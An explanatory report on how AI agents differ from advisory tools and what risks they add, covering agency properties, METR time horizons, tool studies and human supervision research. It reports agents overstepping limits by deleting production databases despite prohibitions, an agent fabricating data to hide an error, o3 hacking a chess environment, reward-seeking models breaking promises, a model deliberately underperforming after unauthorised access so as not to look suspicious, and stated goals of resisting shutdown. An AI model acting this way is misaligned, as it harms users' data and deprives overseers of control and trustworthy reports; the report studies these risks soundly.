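# Agentic AI systems and the risks they add to human learning and decision-making

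## What separates an AI agent from an advisory tool

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a goal from a person and carries out a series of actions to reach it. An advisory tool gives a person information, a draft or a recommendation, and leaves any action to them. Most current systems of both kinds run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and the same model can serve in either role. A chatbot that suggests a flight is an advisory tool. If a company connects that chatbot to a web browser and a payment card and lets it buy the ticket, the chatbot becomes an agent.

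*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes organisations that already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. The spread of agents worries researchers partly because of what the systems might do before anyone checks, and partly because of how relying on them affects people. Someone who hands a task to an agent may never learn to do it, or may stop examining the choices it involves. When the task goes wrong, it can be hard to establish who is responsible, and an institution that has handed over many tasks may struggle to take them back. Advice from a machine can have some of these effects too, so it helps to specify what changes when the machine acts.

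### One trip, booked twice

An advisory tool can suggest actions, but its user has to carry them out. Suppose an employee asks one for flights and hotels for a conference in Lisbon that opens at 9 a.m. It suggests three flights and two hotels. On the airline's site, she finds that one of the flights no longer runs and that the cheaper of the other two lands after midnight. She would rather pay £40 more than arrive that late, so she books the earlier flight. The tool's mistake wasted only a minute of her time because the tool couldn't book anything itself.

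A user can ask an agent in one sentence to get her to a conference for under £500, and give it access to her browser, calendar, email and card. The agent then repeats a loop that Reid and colleagues break into three steps: it plans how to make progress, acts with one of its tools, and observes the outcome. The language model does the planning. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions such as mouse clicks and feeds the results back in. Further software, called the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and sometimes to a memory.

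The agent first checks the calendar and finds a dentist's appointment on Monday afternoon. It then searches for flights and gets forty results. The employee never sees them, so she cannot notice what the agent passed over. It chooses the cheapest, which lands after midnight, without asking her how much she values a night's sleep. When the fare rises at checkout, the agent goes back and finds a cheaper flight from Manchester, and she doesn't see the change of plan. It pays without anyone approving the purchase, then emails the dentist to cancel the appointment, a step she never mentioned. She is next involved when she gets a message saying that the trip is booked.

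*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

The employee could have stayed involved at any of these points. A harness can include approval checkpoints that make the agent pause before it pays. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that whether an agent runs without step-by-step control depends on how someone configures it. Voice assistants such as Siri ask for the user's input at most steps, while a coding agent such as Claude Code can run through many steps from a single prompt. In a survey of companies and developers that Stein cites, 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before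 a human intervened.

### Four properties, each a matter of degree

When the agent took over, the trip changed in several ways at once, and it helps to name each change. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identify four properties that tend to increase a system's agency. They wrote before agents were in wide public use and aimed to anticipate harms, including delayed and systemic ones.

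| Property | What it measures | The trip with an adviser | The trip with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it | Low: the employee decides each step | High: she names a destination and a budget |
| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening | Low: nothing happens until she acts | High: the agent pays and sends email |
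| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if its makers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective | Lower: it answers a question | Higher: it works towards a booking under £500 |
| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time, or look far ahead | Low: each answer mostly stands alone | Higher: the flight determines the hotel dates and the cancelled appointment |

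Chan and colleagues use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, the user types queries, opens and reads papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and looks through the related work by itself. They add that the user would not need to specify which papers were relevant, and would not be able to either, so the same feature brings both convenience and a loss of control. The example is mild because a person still reads the finished review. What changes is mainly underspecification, meaning that the user sets the goal without specifying how to reach it.

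Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree because philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists all define it differently, so any yes-or-no definition, though easier to use, invites confusion. Degrees also have a practical use. Suppose the employee's agent has to ask before it pays. Its directness of impact falls sharply, but its underspecification stays the same, because it still chose among forty flights without her. Asking which property changed, and by how much, might help settle how risky the agent is, while arguing over whether it is "really" an agent would not.

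The properties matter most in combination. A system that can choose freely but cannot act is still an advisory tool. If it can also act, and makes a long series of decisions that build on one another, an odd early choice can shape all the later ones before a person sees any of them.

Chan and colleagues use "agency" narrowly. They make no claim about consciousness or moral standing, and they insist that humans remain responsible for what their systems do. They chose the word to challenge the idea that developers fully control how their systems behave, and they distinguish agency from bugs. The Manchester flight illustrates this distinction because the software did not malfunction but met the employee's stated goal in a way she would have refused.

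Economists have long studied this problem between people. In principal-agent theory, a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows things the principal does not and has somewhat different incentives. A traveller, for example, cannot see every fare, and the travel agent may earn commission on some of them. Chan and colleagues treat the human as the principal and the algorithmic system as the agent, and three of their properties follow almost directly. The agent acts on the principal's behalf (directness of impact), for goals that may be far off (long-term planning), and without instructions on how to proceed (underspecification). Delegation in this sense means handing over both a task and the choice of how to do it. The theory's usual remedies fit software less well, since commission and the fear of losing a client have no obvious effect on a program.

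### Autonomy, automated decisions and other uses of "agentic"

People often use "autonomous" and "agentic" interchangeably. Chan and colleagues distinguish them with the example of a factory robot. The robot may run for months without an operator, which makes it highly autonomous, but it works only inside the factory and affects only the product it makes. They conclude that it has autonomy but no agency. This conclusion is slightly at odds with treating agency as a matter of degree, because autonomy in their scheme corresponds mostly to directness of impact, and the robot scores high on that property. The sensible reading is that directness adds little agency when engineers have already fixed every movement.

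Automated decision-making is an older subject that is more closely related to AI agents. The term covers algorithms that make decisions or carry out policies without human intervention, for instance in courts, hospitals and public services. Researchers have documented serious harms from such systems, and Chan and colleagues regard their own work as a continuation of that research. They see two differences. An agent is given a task without low-level instructions for doing it, and the systems they are concerned with make decisions in open-ended environments over long periods. A program that refuses every benefit claim above a set income can do great damage, but it makes one kind of decision, using a rule that an official wrote. The employee's agent made several kinds of decisions, choosing an airport, a price and a dentist.

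Other authors define "agentic" differently, so readers should check what the word means in each paper. Shavit and colleagues also treat it as a matter of degree, but their components are the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability, and the ability to work with little supervision. By their definition, a system that correctly answers questions about both programming and law has greater goal complexity than a simple text classifier, even though both only advise. Reid and colleagues use a yes-or-no test, under which a system without the plan-act-observe loop is not an agent. A research assistant that loops through web searches for an hour and then returns a report passes that test without changing anything in the outside world. The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in a model of how knowledge can collapse, apply "agentic" to AI that gives recommendations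 about a person's own case, which this report would call advice.

### How far agents act today

Current agents can do everything in the Lisbon example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises a calendar, and installs and tests software. It is harder to determine how long a task people can hand over to an agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made the best-known attempt.

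METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in March 2025. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the time a task takes a human expert, the curve has the form

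P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every 131 days for models since 2023. Its test suite already had few tasks that the newest models could not do, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, presents newer evidence from public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added far longer tasks, as measured by the time people take, and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

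A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The odds of success also vary between tasks of similar length, so an agent does not have an even chance at each one. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used for comparison are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an experienced member of the team.

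Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

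Agents do worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on the work of the research group Epoch AI, where none met the group's standard for employees. So agents are strongest on well-defined work, where a person hands over all the small choices involved, and weaker on work that can't be checked automatically.

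An agent's tools define its action space, the full set of things it can do. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied tools that developers publish through the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers bundle these tools into small programs called servers. From 73,338 candidates on public sites, Stein kept 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for example by editing a file or sending an email. As a check, fourteen specialists each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

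By count, 36% of the tools act and about half only read. But the share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer became popular. Download figures existed for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The shift towards action is large enough to take seriously, but it is mainly evidence of developers' interest, and a similar shift in everyday use can only be inferred.

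From earlier research Stein also draws five attributes of tools that widen the action space and so amplify risk.

| Change that raises risk | What Stein found |
|---|---|
| From reading to acting | Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads |
| From constrained settings to open ones, such as the web | General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads |
| From low stakes to high stakes | Most action tools serve medium-stakes occupations, but servers that can make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026 |
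| From narrow use to use across many fields and countries | Software and IT make up 67% of tools, and the United States about half of downloads |
| From human-written to AI-written tools | The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026 |

The study measures exposure. It does not count harms, and Stein describes the society-wide risks as still mostly theoretical.

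### Does the harm need an agent?

Any claim that agents bring a new risk should be tested by asking whether the same mistake by the same model would still cause harm if its output could take effect only through a person who read it and decided what to do. If the harm would disappear, it requires autonomous action, and otherwise advice alone is enough to cause it.

Buying a ticket to Japan to get cheesecake ingredients is a mistake that depends on an agent, because hardly anyone would fly to Tokyo for them on a chatbot's advice. But when a literature review leaves out an important paper, the reader misses it whether a chatbot summarised the field in one reply or an agent spent an hour searching.

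Many cases will be less clear-cut, because some harms already occur with advisory tools and grow when agents take more actions, faster. The question then is how much the agent adds. If the employee approves every suggestion without reading it, her advisory tool has nearly the directness of impact of an agent, whatever the product is called. How much of the risk comes from the agent affects which safeguards would help. An approval step before payment would have stopped the flight to Japan, but it would not have helped with the missing paper.

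## How autonomous action causes harm

Each of the four properties of agency can cause harm in a different way. A system that chooses its own means may choose one its user would have refused. If it can also act directly, that choice takes effect before anyone sees it. A system trained towards a measurable goal may satisfy the measure while neglecting the goal, and small errors can grow over a long series of decisions. Several of these failures can happen at once, as in three incidents where a coding agent deleted a live database.

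### Three deleted databases

PocketOS sells software to car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data. According to Techzine, it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it on its own, using an API token, which works like a password between programs. The token was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad control over the company's systems at Railway, its cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April the agent made a single call to Railway that took nine seconds to delete the production database of live customer data and its backups.

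The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026). The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. It's less clear how much data PocketOS lost for good. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) states that Railway's chief executive helped restore data, but that a full reconstruction would probably take weeks.

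An advisory tool might have suggested the same deletion, but someone at PocketOS would then have had to run the command. That person would have had more than nine seconds to notice that the command pointed at live data, though they might still have missed it.

In the second incident, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's social media posts, reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent could still change the live database, and it deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It also fabricated data that covered up the error, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). An advisory tool could only have recommended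 a change during the freeze, and Lemkin would have had to carry it out himself.

The third case is less well documented. AI Eng Simplified, a newsletter, reports that in March 2026 the coding agent Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online community. The agent had been asked, or had decided, to clear up duplicates it had created by mistake. An AI that only gave advice couldn't have created the duplicates, so there would have been nothing to clear up.

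Most of the published detail about PocketOS and Replit comes from the two founders, who had reason to be angry with their suppliers. Three incidents also can't establish how often agents do this, since nobody knows how many similar jobs ended well. The "confessions" that the agents wrote afterwards, which press coverage emphasized, are weak evidence about causes, because a model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation that may not match what produced the command. The agents' permissions are more informative, since in each case the agent could delete a live database and nothing outside the model stopped it.

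### Choosing a means that nobody wanted

Underspecification also makes agents useful. Chan and colleagues argue that a more agentic system searches a larger space of solutions, so it may find one that is much more efficient than anything a person would have thought of. They cite the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that looked confusing at the time. The worst a strange move can do in Go is lose the game, but a coding agent with a powerful access token can delete a database while trying to get past a credential problem.

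Users can prevent some of these harms by giving fuller instructions. Someone who tells an AI travel agent not to touch the rest of her calendar will probably keep her dentist's appointment. But nobody can list every means they would reject, and writing instructions is itself work, so an agent that needs a rule for every step saves the user little effort.

In the PocketOS and Replit cases, the people in charge had already prohibited the kind of action that did the damage. A rule written in ordinary language works only if the model applies it to the case at hand. The PocketOS agent was working on a staging task and may not have treated its command as one that would destroy live data. This is a guess, but it would explain how a clearly worded prohibition could fail.

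Advisers can also propose bad ways to reach a goal, but the person applies any unstated requirements when they act. The employee booking a trip to Lisbon never had to say that she disliked late arrivals, because she chose the flight herself.

### When a mistake takes effect at once

An AI agent that acts directly, instead of giving advice the user can read first, may make a mistake that the user discovers only through its consequences. The speed of software makes this worse. Even an attentive person could not have stopped the PocketOS deletion after it began.

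This is why permissions matter more than instructions for limiting the damage. An instruction only makes an action less likely, but a permission can block it entirely, because another program enforces permissions whatever the model produces. If the token at PocketOS had covered only its intended function, Railway would have refused the same command from the same model, and PocketOS would have had only a failed task and an error message.

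Of the four properties, directness of impact most clearly shows whether a harm needs an agent. All three deletions required a system that could change a live database. If the system had only given advice, a person would have had to run the command. That person might have been careless, but they would have had a chance to review the command first. Why people so often approve things they should have stopped is a question about supervision.

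### Satisfying the score instead of the goal

Goal-directedness causes trouble when training rewards a different goal from the one people intended. Chan and colleagues describe a system trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. It left the course and circled endlessly, earning a high score without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a system exploits its reward signal to reach a goal in a way its designers did not foresee and may not want. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

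Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, the method used in the boat example. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often a program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the grader might run a set of tests on the finished program. The model can pass these tests either by writing better code or by editing the tests.

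*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won by normal play, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. In one approach, it edited the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. The researchers chose an unwinnable game, so these figures don't show how often models cheat at tasks they can do honestly. If o3 had only been able to suggest moves to a human player, it could not have hacked the environment and would have lost.

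Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that larger models and longer training could bring abrupt increases in reward hacking, because more capable models are better at finding unforeseen ways to score. They worried about the effects in finance, health care and law, and added that designers might release such systems anyway if other people would bear the harm. Later experiments support the link between capability and reward hacking. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploits learned in training carry over to new tasks and become more frequent in more capable models, even as the models get better at the intended tasks.

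The boat needed no information about how it was scored, because circling happened to earn points. A language model, however, can learn a lot about its grader and may come to produce whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

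Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how a model's behavior depends on what it has learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on large sets of fictional documents they had generated, such as memos, articles and training manuals. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

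They ran the test on two versions of o3, saved early and late in a capabilities training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though those same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred completion. The late version could keep its promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, produced the same pattern.

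One alternative explanation is that later versions are better at learning from documents. To test this, Højmark and colleagues used choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and set the grader's preference against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Over four versions of o3 and 14 coding tests, the model increasingly chose the grader's preference, though the rise was clear on some tests and mixed on others. Its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, whereas better learning from documents should have changed those choices too.

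The researchers also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the models' particular tricks, so the result suggests that the models had learned something broader than a few exploits.

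The evidence for growth during training may not generalise far, because it comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and the researchers had to alter the models to measure them. Still, the experiment by Højmark and colleagues goes further than the examples of systems exploiting a score that Chan and colleagues had in 2023. It provides evidence that a model's honesty can come to depend on what it has learned about the scorer.

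If training penalises shortcuts that appear in a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Anyone who read only the reasoning could then think the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it had mainly stopped writing about them.

Developers can apply such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in around 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such error. Redwood believes this makes the model's reasoning a less reliable guide to whether it intends to misbehave. This matters especially for agents, because their written reasoning may be the only place where a planned shortcut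 is visible before it takes effect.

All of these findings come from tests or training, and they include no recorded harm to a user. OpenAI, which has studied how models reason about graders and oversight, states that such reasoning does not in itself cause harm. It becomes dangerous when it leads to an action that matters. The fabricated data in the Replit case made a failed job look successful, as a reward-seeking model might do. But an ordinary error could have the same result, and nobody has traced the fabrication to how Replit's model was trained.

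Reward hacking can happen without an agent. An adviser that has learned to please a grader may give wrong answers that look right, and a reader may act on them. An agent has more exploits to choose from because it can change the tests, the records or the game board, while an adviser can change only what it tells someone.

### How errors build up over a hundred steps

Suppose that a task takes *n* steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then

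P(success) = *p*^*n*

Small differences in reliability become very large over long tasks.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

If any single error ruined a task, an agent that gets 99 out of 100 steps right would fail nearly two-thirds of its 100-step tasks. But most errors don't ruin a task, because an agent observes the outcome of each action and can correct its mistakes. If it writes faulty code and a test fails, for example, it can rewrite the code and run the test again.

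If the agent catches and fixes a share *c* of its errors, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). An agent that is 99% reliable per step and repairs nine errors out of ten still makes as many mistakes as before, but only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length, which suggests that failure often depends on something about the task rather than on a chance error at a single step. One error can also cause others. If the agent in the Lisbon example had misread the conference date, it could have booked the flight, hotel and airport transfer for the wrong week. Each booking would have matched the agent's plan, so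 checking them against the plan would not have revealed the mistake.

Some actions also can't be repaired. An agent can rewrite a bad paragraph many times, but it can't unsend an email, and it may not be able to recover a payment. The simple formula applies fully to actions like these. Suppose an agent takes one irreversible action a day and gets it right 99.9% of the time. Over a year, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake is about 31%. At ten such actions a day, it is about 97%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real agent, but they show why a failure rate that is acceptable for drafting may be unacceptable for deleting.

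The formula also weights every failure equally. A failed test might waste a minute, while the PocketOS deletion caused a 30-hour outage. An agent could therefore become more reliable on average and still do more damage if people trusted it with more serious actions because of its better record.

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the system around it. Deleting a database is only a nuisance if a recent copy exists elsewhere. At PocketOS, the call that deleted the database also deleted the backups. If the company had kept a copy that the agent had no permission to access, it could have recovered after a delay. This safeguard works even if nobody notices the mistake in time, so it is especially suitable for actions that take seconds.

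Agents can also cause harm while trying to fix a problem, as happened in two of the three database incidents. At PocketOS the agent was trying to fix a credential problem, and at DataTalks.Club it was trying to clean up duplicates it had created. Neither original problem sounds serious. An agent that stopped at the first obstacle would have done far less harm in both cases, though it would be less useful on most days. The ability to recover from errors makes long tasks possible, but it also leads agents to take further actions in situations that have already gone wrong.

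An agent can carry an early mistake through every later step before anyone checks its work. A person following twenty instructions from a chatbot may also carry an early mistake through all of them, but because they perform each step themselves, they have a chance to stop when the screen doesn't match the chatbot's description.

Harm can also build up over many separate decisions, each too minor to attract attention. Chan and colleagues call these harms systemic and delayed. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. Correcting any one of its decisions would have done little to reduce the total harm.

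### Gaining access, money and influence

Long-term planning may also favour instrumental goals, which are useful as steps towards other goals. Some, such as getting money, help with almost anything, from curing a disease to winning an election. Chan and colleagues call these convergent instrumental goals and note that many involve gaining power over the environment or other people. A capable agent with a harmless task might therefore seek money, access or influence to help it finish, without anyone having told it to.

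The evidence in 2023 was limited. Chan and colleagues cited an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth and persuading its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues noted that a model that expresses a goal in text does not necessarily pursue it in the world.

Newer evidence includes actions, though on a small scale. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's own testing in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The PocketOS agent's use of an overly powerful token also fits the description, but it is a more ordinary case, in which the agent needed access to get past an obstacle and used what it had. Neither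 case involved gathering power for later use, and the PocketOS agent's attempt to complete its task is enough to explain what it did.

It is harder to tell whether any model pursues such goals across tasks. A model might seek a grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid being modified and to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues explain that their measure can't distinguish between these motives, since both kinds of model would behave the same way under supervision. They would behave differently only once the grader could no longer affect the outcome, because the second kind would then have no reason to keep pleasing it.

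Good behaviour in a safety test would not rule out power-seeking, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model identified a choice between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user for that reason. The evidence so far shows that agents sometimes take access that nobody meant them to have to finish a task. They may also seek power more generally, but neither the incidents nor the tests have established this.

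Keeping AI systems as advisers would remove only some of the danger. Chan and colleagues discuss recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see on social media. When developers train such a system to increase engagement over a long period, it has an incentive to change what its users want, because users with more predictable tastes are easier to keep watching. The system can't spend users' money or delete their files, but it may be able to change their tastes just by choosing what to show them.

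## Why supervising an agent is harder than judging advice

Users can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes by noticing them in time, so companies that sell agents tell users to check what the agent does and approve risky steps. Laws such as the EU's AI Act also require human oversight of high-risk systems. But supervising an agent is a different task from judging advice, and people often supervise badly.

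With the advisory tool, the employee planning her trip to Lisbon only had to compare three flights, and she could take all afternoon. To supervise the agent, she would have to follow dozens of steps as they happened, remember what she had asked for and work out where each step was leading. The agent would carry on even if she looked away, so to keep her dentist's appointment she would have to notice one email before it went out.

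Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that evaluating a document returned by a search engine takes much less effort than keeping track of a long plan while an agent carries it out. The user also has to do their own work while checking the agent's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Reid and colleagues cite, concludes that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails.

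For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised. The resulting framework has seven stages. Developers plan the task, monitor the agent or wait while it runs, and review the result. If something is wrong, they teach the agent with another prompt or fix the code by hand. Some also update files that will guide the agent next time. Thomas Sheridan's older framework, which described people supervising autopilots and industrial robots, had no separate stage for waiting. The developers clearly distinguished waiting from monitoring, because while they waited they planned another task, supervised another agent or, in one case, watched YouTube.

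### An old problem in automation

Researchers studied this kind of job long before language models existed. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave operators least prepared when they are most needed. The machine does the routine work, so the operator gets less practice and loses touch with the details. When something unusual happens that the machine can't handle, the operator has to step in with little recent experience.

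Later research found that people tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. It can occur without an agent, as when a doctor accepts a mistaken diagnosis from a computer program that only gives advice.

Another line of research studies operators who fall "out of the loop", where it matters more that the machine acts rather than only advises. People who move from doing a task to watching a machine do it tend to lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. They may then fail to see that they need to intervene, or not know how. Much of this research began in aviation and other industrial settings, but recent experiments with AI agents have found similar problems in ordinary computer work.

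### Too much work to review

Agents can produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

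The company reached its target after ten months. By then the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This pattern suggests that reviewers had little attention to spare, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The company relied on automated review to make up the difference.

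The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. This counts against the worry about thinner review, because if human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, such a large cut in human review should have led to more reversals.

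But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes, and automated reviewers may have caught some faults people no longer looked for. The results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but quality could still be declining slowly.

A pull request is only a proposal until someone accepts it, so this kind of overload can happen even when AI only advises. But the company's response moved it closer to using agents, because by the end nearly a third of pull requests received no human review.

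### Requests that look harmless

A supervisor may have time to check an action but lack the information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, some steps later, asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

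Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
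| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Context helped considerably, but reviewers took at least twice as long to decide as they did with the short description. The benefit of the summary sentence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, reviewers who saw it approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those who had only the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real supervisors see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, which probably makes it harder to stay alert.

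### Approving out of habit

When almost every request is harmless, people get used to saying yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent. By itself, this rate is weak evidence of such a habit, since most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

In a more informative study of 1,053 paid testers, experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt during each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts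 with an automated check. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers refused so much less often later in a session, since the stakes hadn't changed.

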